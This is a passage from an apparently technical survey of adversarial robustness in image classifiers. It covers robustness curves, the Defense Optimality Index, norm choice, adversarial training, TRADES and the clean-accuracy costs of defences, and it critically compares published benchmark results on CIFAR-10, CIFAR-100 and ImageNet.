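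2. Move the image in the direction that lowers L, and project it back into the budget and the legal pixel range.
3. If the label is now wrong, record the change if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the budget by a small fraction.
4. If the label becomes right again, enlarge the budget by a small fraction.
5. Repeat with ever smaller adjustments, and return the smallest harmful change.

The estimate in step 1 is the size of the current change plus L/‖∇L‖, where for an ℓ∞ budget ‖∇L‖ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, apart from the limits on pixel values. The earlier example had 3,072 weights of size 0.05 and a score of 3, so the smallest harmful change is 3/(3,072 × 0.05) = 0.0195, or about 5/255. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so the method keeps correcting the budget.

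A minimum-norm attack can also miss a smaller harmful change, so the distances it finds are upper bounds and the measured curve lies on or above the true one. *AttackBench* (2024) describes the problem as harder than a fixed-budget attack, because the search has to find a harmful change and make it small. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, reports that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the size of the smallest harmful change. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound for a smoothed classifier, because the curve from its certified radii lies below the true one, apart from a small chance of a false certificate.

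### Curves that cross

Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at others. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove that, for any two sets of budgets with no budget in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

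They found the same problem in small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. The accuracies below are under PGD.

| Training method | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

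Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. A paper that reported only one of these budgets could have ranked it first, third or last, depending on the budget chosen. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported a single budget and only five examined a wide range.

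A curve can also show that a defence is fitted too closely to the perturbation size used in the benchmark. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of two networks trained for ε = 0.1 changed slope at about that value. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough from the images to pass the test.

### Reducing a curve to its area

Dividing the area under a robustness curve by the width of the range of budgets gives the curve's average height. A higher average means more robustness over that range, but not necessarily higher clean accuracy.

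Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, provide an example. They train one network against several budgets and give it the budget as an extra input. A setting M controls how often training uses unmodified images, about one time in five for M = 1 and one in three for M = 2. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the results are:

| ℓ∞ budget | M = 1 | M = 2 |
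|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 94.19% | 94.56% |
| 1/255 | 88.98% | 88.49% |
| 2/255 | 82.62% | 82.32% |
| 4/255 | 69.40% | 68.87% |
| 8/255 | 48.27% | 46.63% |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and multiplies the average height of each segment by its width. For M = 1 the average height from 0 to 8/255 is

[1 × (94.19 + 88.98)/2 + 1 × (88.98 + 82.62)/2 + 2 × (82.62 + 69.40)/2 + 4 × (69.40 + 48.27)/2] / 8 = 70.6%.

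The same calculation gives 69.9% for M = 2. Its clean accuracy is 0.37 points higher than that of M = 1, but its area is 0.7 points lower.

Neither result reliably shows which setting is more robust, because the attack was PGD with 20 steps. When Hou and Liu also ran AutoAttack on the M = 2 network, its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.63% to 24.47%, and the average height fell 13 points to 56.9%. They give no AutoAttack results for M = 1, and an attack that lowers one curve by 13 points could easily reverse a difference of 0.7.

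The classifier also changes along each curve, because Hou and Liu give the network the budget of the attack it is about to face, which a defender rarely knows. When they fixed the budget input at 8/255 in a smaller ResNet-18 version, clean accuracy was 87.44% instead of 93.85%.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested fixed classifiers with AutoAttack. Their method, SIP-AT, leaves the most important pixels of each image unchanged during adversarial training. The figures are averages over five training runs of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

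| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary adversarial training | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 83.85% | 86.07% |
| 1/255 | 80.07% | 81.26% |
| 2/255 | 75.96% | 75.73% |
| 4/255 | 66.31% | 63.04% |
| 8/255 | 45.52% | 36.50% |

The accuracy curves for SIP-AT and ordinary adversarial training cross at a perturbation budget just below 2/255. Averaged over budgets up to 2/255, SIP-AT is more accurate, at 81.1% against 80.0%, but averaged over budgets up to 8/255, ordinary adversarial training leads by 65.7% to 62.5%. Both comparisons use the same measurements, so the ranking depends on the largest budget included in the average.

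Hou and Liu average the accuracies at the tested budgets, so their result also depends on how those budgets are spaced. Budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 are closer together at the low end, so the mean gives small changes more weight than the area under the accuracy curve does. For their ResNet-18 networks under PGD, the mean is higher for training at 4/255 than at 8/255 (70.6% against 69.8%), but the area is higher for training at 8/255 (64.9% against 64.5%).

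The way a classifier will be used determines which perturbation budgets deserve the most weight. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. People detected changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time and changes of 4/255 more than half the time, but almost always missed the smallest ones. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to small changes matters more. The argument is reasonable where a person checks the inputs, although the participants had seen examples and knew what to look for. It is weak for an automatic system whose inputs nobody inspects.

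Clean accuracy also complicates comparisons of area, because the curve starts there. Cinà and colleagues consider it unfair to compare models with different clean accuracies by area, and *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for control tasks, normalises the area for clean performance. But dividing a classifier's average accuracy along the curve by its clean accuracy has the same weakness as the robustness gap, because a classifier that gives every input the same label would score 100%.

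### Changes of rank and the Defense Optimality Index

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of curves considered here. It covers 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences, using 1,000 images for each and the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

They ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how much the budget affects the ranking. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. However, small differences in accuracy can produce large changes in rank. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, the three most robust models are within one percentage point of each other, or ten images out of 1,000, while the sampling error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points.

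Scionis and colleagues show one pair of ℓ∞ curves that cross beyond the standard budget, for two ImageNet models, and say it is the only such case they observed. Their other results imply that more ℓ∞ curves cross at some budget. On CIFAR-10, the model labelled C6 is less accurate than C4 at 8/255 (66.7% versus 67.9%) but has a larger area under its curve. C6 must therefore be more accurate than C4 at some other budgets, though the accuracies at 8/255 and the areas are not enough to tell whether those budgets are above or below 8/255.

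To avoid choosing one budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest of the smallest harmful changes found for any model in the pool. These distances describe an imaginary model that matches the best available defence on every image. Its curve is the "defence frontier", and

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the frontier.

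Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. By then every model's curve has also reached zero, so a model's area is simply its average smallest harmful change:

DOI(f) = average of d_f(x) / average of max over all models g of d_g(x).

Suppose a pool has two models. Fooling model A takes a change of 6/255 on every image. Fooling model B takes 1/255 on half the images and 13/255 on the other half. The average distances are 6/255 for A, 7/255 for B and 9.5/255 for the frontier, so A's DOI is 63% and B's is 74%. At 4/255, however, A labels every image correctly and B only half of them.

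The index does not require choosing a single ε, but it still depends on the range of budgets. It gives equal weight to all budgets up to the largest distance found for any image and model, and B scores higher than A because of changes larger than 8/255. If the range stopped at 8/255, B's distances of 13/255 would count as 8/255, its average would fall to 4.5/255, and A would score higher. Large budgets can also be uninformative. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then label more than 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly.

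The pool of models affects the scores but not the order of the models already in it. A new defence that raises the frontier lowers every existing DOI by the same factor, so a DOI of 80% is meaningful only with a list of the models in the pool.

The pool of attacks can change both the models' scores and their order. Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-norm attacks into sets that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the ℓ0 score of one CIFAR-10 model, C9, from 60.8% to 64.6%. More queries cannot increase the size of the smallest perturbation found that makes C9 misclassify an image, so the frontier must have fallen faster than C9's curve.

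The order of the models was the same for all three sets in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and the differences in the other two were small. This is good evidence that the number of queries matters little within this collection of attacks, but weaker evidence about other attacks, because the collection contains only white-box attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks do not faithfully test defences that mask their gradients. The attacks would overestimate distances for a masked network at every budget, so its DOI would be too high.

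### Robustness under different norms

A curve of accuracy against perturbation budget still depends on the choice of norm, which can change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose linear classifier A has 100 weights of 0.1 and linear classifier B has a single weight of 2. Both give an input a score of 1, so the attacker must lower the score by 1 to reach the boundary. Under ℓ∞, that takes a change of 0.1 against A and 0.5 against B, so B is more robust. Under ℓ2, it takes 1.0 against A and 0.5 against B, so A is more robust. If each coordinate can move by at most 0.5, the attacker must change 20 coordinates to defeat A but only one to defeat B.

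Classifier A depends a little on many coordinates, so small changes across all of them can affect it, while Classifier B depends on one coordinate and is exposed to a large change there. Risse and colleagues show that a linear classifier's curve has the same shape under every ℓp norm, but that two such curves may cross under one norm and not under another. For deep networks, the shape can also differ between norms.

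Robustness to ℓ2 changes guarantees some robustness to ℓ∞ changes, and vice versa, but not much. On CIFAR-10, withstanding every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees resistance only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. Withstanding every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 guarantees resistance only to ℓ2 changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

The CIFAR-10 results of Scionis and colleagues show how large the differences can be. The table below gives accuracies under their strongest set of attacks, and its last column ranks each model among the 20 by DOI under ℓ0.

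| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ0 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 13 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% | 19 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 5 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 2 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 1 |

C6 has the highest DOI under ℓ∞, but its accuracy falls to 7.8% under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 12. That budget changes each colour value by only 1/255 if the attacker spreads it evenly over an image, but it is enough to shift 12 values across their full range, which is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. C16 ranks first under ℓ0 but has 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack.

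The clearest comparison is between C10 and C11, two ResNet-18 networks from the same paper. C11, which was trained against ℓ2 changes, is 13 points less accurate than C10 under ℓ∞, but 12 points more accurate under ℓ2 and 39 points more accurate under ℓ1. If an attacker can choose among these three budgets, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of its three figures, which is 4.4% for C10 and 43.6% for C11.

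Training against several norms does not guarantee a better result. C9 was trained against all three norms but is less accurate than C11 under each. C9 comes from a 2020 paper and C11 from a 2021 paper, so other improvements in training may explain part of the difference. Risse and colleagues similarly found that a small network trained with a margin penalty for ℓ∞ had better curves under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 than one trained to cover all ℓp norms.

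Rankings under different norms agree more closely on ImageNet. Three of the ten models, all from one paper, rank in the top four under every norm, although they were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. But the model with the highest accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 54.1%, has only 15.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 3, while one of those three models has 51.3% at the first budget and 31.3% at the second.

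## What robust training does, and what it costs in clean accuracy

Most of the robust networks compared so far went through adversarial training, which attacks a network while it is learning and adjusts it to resist each attack. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues set a different goal:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

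The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most harmful allowed change to an image while the network stays fixed. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters so that even this change does little harm. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed change can make the network mislabel it.

### One step of adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each training step goes as follows:

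1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, then run PGD on it for seven steps of 2/255 against the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust θ to lower that loss.

By the time the same image comes up again the network has changed, so the attack starts afresh from a new random point.

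Step 4 holds the worst alteration fixed, even though adjusting θ also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point that attains it. The theorem's conditions do not hold exactly here, since rectified linear units have corners and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

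A linear classifier shows what this does to the weights. An attacker can lower its score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so with labels y = ±1 and the logistic loss, adversarial training minimises

E[log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))].

In the earlier example with 3,072 faint pixels, each pixel had a signal of μ = 0.01. Adding a small weight v to one pixel raises the average score for the correct class by 0.01v but lets an attacker with a budget of 8/255 lower it by 0.031v. Robust training therefore sets the weights of all these pixels to zero, although together they gave a clean accuracy of 98.7%. If μ were 0.05, it would keep them. Researchers disagree about whether robust training on photographs must also reduce clean accuracy.

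Robust training needs a strong enough attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step fast gradient sign method at this budget, the network learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that one step produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up giving every image the same label, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate.

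The largest CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" was a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 points. The adversarially trained network was 50.0% accurate under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step version.

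### TRADES and its weight

The loss that Mądry and colleagues used depends only on altered images. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of the error into natural and boundary error, has a separate term for each:

min over θ of E[ L(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(p(x), p(x + δ)) ].

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, L is a loss such as cross-entropy, and β is a weight that the paper writes as 1/λ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is the largest disagreement an attacker can create between the network's predictions for the original and altered images.

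The true label does not appear in the second term of the TRADES loss. If a network calls a dog "cat" both before and after every attack, only the first term pushes it towards "dog". Training can therefore apply the second term to unlabelled images. When β, the weight on the second term, is 0, TRADES is ordinary training. When β is very large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same answer.

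Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, with a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Five of them show the pattern:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, increasing β over the same range lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised accuracy under attack from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST being the easier task.

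The trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, varied β for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million synthetic images. Clean accuracy was 92.46% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.32% at β = 2, compared with 91.12% and 63.35% at β = 5, and 90.25% and 63.19% at β = 8. Raising β from 5 to 8 therefore lowered clean accuracy without improving accuracy under AutoAttack. The network is larger than the ResNet-18, but even its least robust setting, β = 2, had higher clean and adversarial accuracy than every row of the table above, and under a stronger attack.

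### Progress on CIFAR-10 from 2018 to 2024

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench shows the progress of adversarial training. All entries below use ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, except TRADES, which used 0.031.

| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
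| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Among networks trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, adversarial accuracy rose by 13 points between 2018 and 2020, but clean accuracy fell by about two points. Clean accuracy recovered when researchers added training images. The two 2020 entries come from the same paper and have the same architecture, and the one trained with added images is 5.8 points more accurate on clean images and 8.7 points more accurate under attack.

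Synthetic images can do much the same work. Wang, Pang and colleagues generated theirs with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, so the improvement required no new photographs. To isolate the effect, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 for the same number of steps each time and varied only the supply of synthetic images:

| Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
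| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

The first million images added 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 9.0 points of adversarial accuracy. The next 49 million added 0.1 and 1.2 points, respectively.

Much of the benefit of synthetic images comes from preventing overfitting. Without them, the network's adversarial accuracy on test images peaked at 54.37% after 91 of 400 passes through the data, then fell to 45.29%. By the end, the network was nearly 60 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. With a million synthetic images, the decline disappeared, which made longer training worthwhile. With 20 million, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised clean accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58% and adversarial accuracy from 63.69% to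 67.31%.

Image quality also affects both accuracies. Training on a million crude images, which the diffusion model generated in five steps, gave 88.92% clean and 57.78% adversarial accuracy, compared with 91.12% and 63.35% for images generated in 20 steps.

A larger network helped less than the data did. With the same million images and training schedule, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 91.98% clean and 65.54% adversarial accuracy, 0.9 and 2.2 points higher than the WideResNet-28-10. With 50 million images, the larger network's lead in adversarial accuracy grew to 3.5 points, but the two networks were trained on different schedules.

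Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to find the best balance between size and data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on the quality of the images. The formulas implied that the 2023 record holder was too large for the computation spent on training it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by spending the same computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and showing it more images. Its adversarial accuracy was 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than the larger network's, and its clean accuracy was 93.11%, 0.14 points lower. With more computation they then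 trained the WideResNet-94-16 at the top of the leaderboard.

The constant E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues use it to predict that adversarial accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take roughly a billion times the computation they used for their best network. This is a very long extrapolation, but they found some support for the ceiling in a small study of people. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set is 90.46%.

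Using these answers and those of GPT-4, they judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Excluding those images raises the network's adversarial accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three researchers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result casts doubt on the assumption behind the 8/255 budget that changes of this size don't alter the true label.

### The average cost across 186 models

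The 2018 network's clean accuracy was 7.64 points below that of RobustBench's undefended model, and the 2024 network's was 1.10 points below. These differences depend on which undefended model is the reference, so Bunzel compared each of VanillaBench's 186 robust models with several undefended ones.

From the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, Bunzel took the best accuracy, the median, and the median of the top ten. He also used the best result up to the year in which each robust model appeared, and the accuracy of an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture. The models fall into four tracks:

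| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean adversarial accuracy | Best undefended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

The mean clean-accuracy costs, in points, are:

| Track | Best | Best by that year | Top-ten median | Median | Matched architecture | Direct matches only |
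|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.01 | 11.92 | 11.79 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.71 | 7.70 | 7.50 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.47 | 29.40 | 27.19 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.88 | 17.76 | 16.73 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

These figures come from Bunzel's tables, but some of his captions contradict them. In one caption he writes that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the mean in the table is 87.49%.

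Comparing robust models with undefended models of the same architecture removes a third or more of the apparent loss in clean accuracy on every track, because many robust models use older or weaker architectures than the undefended record holders. Using undefended records from the same year makes almost no difference, since the CIFAR-10 records were already 99.37% in 2019 and 99.50% in 2020.

The means cover defences published between 2018 and 2024, including some that barely work. Today's best defences lose less clean accuracy on some tracks. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models trail the best undefended result by an average of 5.85 points under ℓ∞ and 5.70 under ℓ2. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they still trail it by 21.21 and 13.06 points.

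### Weaknesses in the undefended references

Bunzel also calculated the Papers with Code references without entries marked as using extra training data. The best accuracy did not change on any track, which suggests that the markings are unreliable. The ImageNet record belongs to CoCa, a model trained on image-text pairs, which the ImageNet training set does not contain. Bunzel does not name the models behind the two CIFAR records, but the CIFAR-10 record of 99.50% matches the accuracy that Google researchers published in 2020 for their largest Vision Transformer, which was pretrained on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million images. For at least ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the "no extra data" record is not a fair reference for a network trained only on the standard training set.

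Matching by architecture also has problems. Bunzel found matches for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these are proxies, which are similar architectures used when the exact one had no undefended result. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% clean accuracy stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. One robust WideResNet-70-16 on the ℓ2 track has clean accuracy 0.40 points higher than this proxy. In all nine direct matches on that track, the robust model's clean accuracy is at least 0.84 points lower than the undefended model's.

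On CIFAR-100, the proxies appear to include a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. Bunzel places the most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. That puts the match at 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest matched drop in clean accuracy on the track, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same error, since another WideResNet-70-16, from 2020, has 60.86% clean accuracy, exactly 34.48 points below 95.34%. An accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-100 would be within a point of the record, whereas an undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75%.

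If the reference accuracy were 80.75%, the top CIFAR-100 model's drop in clean accuracy would be 5.62 points instead of 20.21. Each such correction would lower the track's mean drop by about 0.4 points, so the published mean of 17.47 is probably too high. The 13.96-point figure from direct matches doesn't have this problem, but it is based on only ten models.

Even directly matched models can differ in training recipe. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on RobustBench and 96.00% in the architecture's original paper, which Bunzel used as his reference. That 1.22-point difference is larger than the top model's entire loss of clean accuracy on RobustBench. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used the older of two published sets of weights, which came from a recipe that gives lower accuracy, so he may understate how much clean accuracy is lost by robust models trained with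 newer recipes. Many of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on extra images that their undefended matches lacked.

A cleaner measurement trains the same architecture on the same data with and without the defence. The ResNet of Mądry and colleagues comes close, with its cost of 7.9 points. Zhang and colleagues trained an undefended WideResNet-34-10 to 95.29%, which puts the cost of TRADES at 6.7 points with β = 1 and 10.4 points with β = 6. There is no such pair for the top CIFAR-10 model, and its cost depends heavily on the substitute:

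| Undefended reference | Clean accuracy | Cost for the top model (93.68%) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.10 |
| WideResNet-40-8, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16 | 95.34% | 1.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10 in VanillaBench | 96.00% | 2.32 |
| Median on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 5.22 |
| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 5.82 |

The references in the upper rows better show how robust training affected a network of this general kind. The bottom row is closer to what a user gives up by choosing this network over the most accurate classifier available.

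### Mixed classifiers

Another way to reduce the cost is to run an accurate network and a robust one side by side and combine their answers. In the simplest version, the combined class probabilities are

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_accurate(x) + α · p_robust(x).

Suppose α = 0.6 and the image shows a dog. On the unmodified image, the robust network wrongly predicts "cat", by 0.45 to 0.40, while the accurate network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. The mixture gives "dog" 0.64 and is correct. An attacker can easily make the accurate network give "cat" 0.99 instead. If the robust network gives "dog" 0.85 and "cat" 0.10, the mixture predicts "dog", by 0.51 to 0.46. But if the robust network gives "dog" 0.60 and "cat" 0.30, the mixture predicts "cat", by 0.58 to 0.36, although the robust network alone would have been right.

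In general, the accurate network cannot overturn the robust network's correct prediction if the robust network's lead for the correct class exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here. A mixture therefore works best when the robust network is much more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, widens this difference by applying a nonlinear transformation to the robust network's outputs before mixing, without retraining either network.

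RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at rank 6, with 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% adversarial accuracy. It combines a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. The rank 5 network, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, matches the description of that WideResNet. If it is the one MixedNUTS uses, mixing raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by 1.0. An earlier mixture at rank 8, which uses a third network to control the mixing, has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% adversarial accuracy. Bunzel reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest drop in clean accuracy on this track, 4.27 points below the best undefended result, but that figure belongs to the rank 8 mixture, and the drop for MixedNUTS is 4.31 points.

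MixedNUTS is 0.41 points more accurate on clean images than RobustBench's undefended model, but its robustness may still have reduced its clean accuracy. One of its two components is an undefended network with a different architecture from that model, so MixedNUTS should be compared with that component, whose clean accuracy the leaderboard does not list. MixedNUTS also needs more computation, because a user has to run two large networks on every image.

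### A 2026 method that claims a smaller cost

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, examine whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because of how it treats images close to the decision boundary. They define these as images that the network labels correctly but that an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, can make it mislabel. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and weakened the training attacks on these images only. Adversarial accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved when they kept a small perturbation. Weakening the attacks on all the other images sharply reduced adversarial accuracy.

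Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a small fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also adds a second term to the loss. To compute this term, it makes two versions of each image, for instance by cropping it differently, attacks both, and blends the attacked versions. The term penalises the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. This is meant to make the network's response change gradually as a perturbation grows, as long as the label stays the same.

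The paper compares RAAT with earlier methods on the same architectures, averaging three training runs each. Cons-AT, one of the baselines, also encourages consistent predictions across two versions of an image. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
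| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

The claim holds up against TRADES. On the WideResNet-28-10, RAAT has 2.2 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and almost the same adversarial accuracy. Compared with plain adversarial training, RAAT has 0.8 points more adversarial accuracy, but it doesn't reduce the loss of clean accuracy, because its 0.05-point lead there is well within the variation between runs. On the ResNet-18, RAAT leads Cons-AT by less than 0.3 points on both measures, which is about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet-28-10, Cons-AT has 60.84% clean accuracy and RAAT has 59.89%, and their adversarial accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other.

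The gains are somewhat clearer when Wang, Ye and colleagues add their ideas to ReBAT, a stronger 2023 method. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises from 82.09% to 82.76% and adversarial accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

The paper also ranks methods by the average of clean and adversarial accuracy, and RAAT comes first of ten on CIFAR-100 with 42.09. A network can do fairly well on this average without any robustness. VanillaBench lists an undefended PreActResNet-18 with 72.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Even with zero adversarial accuracy, it would average 36.5, within two points of the lowest-scoring of the ten defences. The harmonic mean, which the paper uses elsewhere, would be zero.

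The main comparisons in *Robust Alignment* include no undefended network, so they show how robust methods differ from one another but not how much clean accuracy robust training loses. Relative to VanillaBench's 96.00% for the WideResNet-28-10, plain adversarial training loses 8.51 points and RAAT loses 8.46. Wang, Ye and colleagues follow a convention of adding no training images, which keeps their comparison fair but excludes the most effective known way to reduce this loss. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES and a million synthetic images, reaching 63.35% adversarial accuracy and 91.12% clean accuracy, which is 4.88 points below the same reference.

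## Whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable

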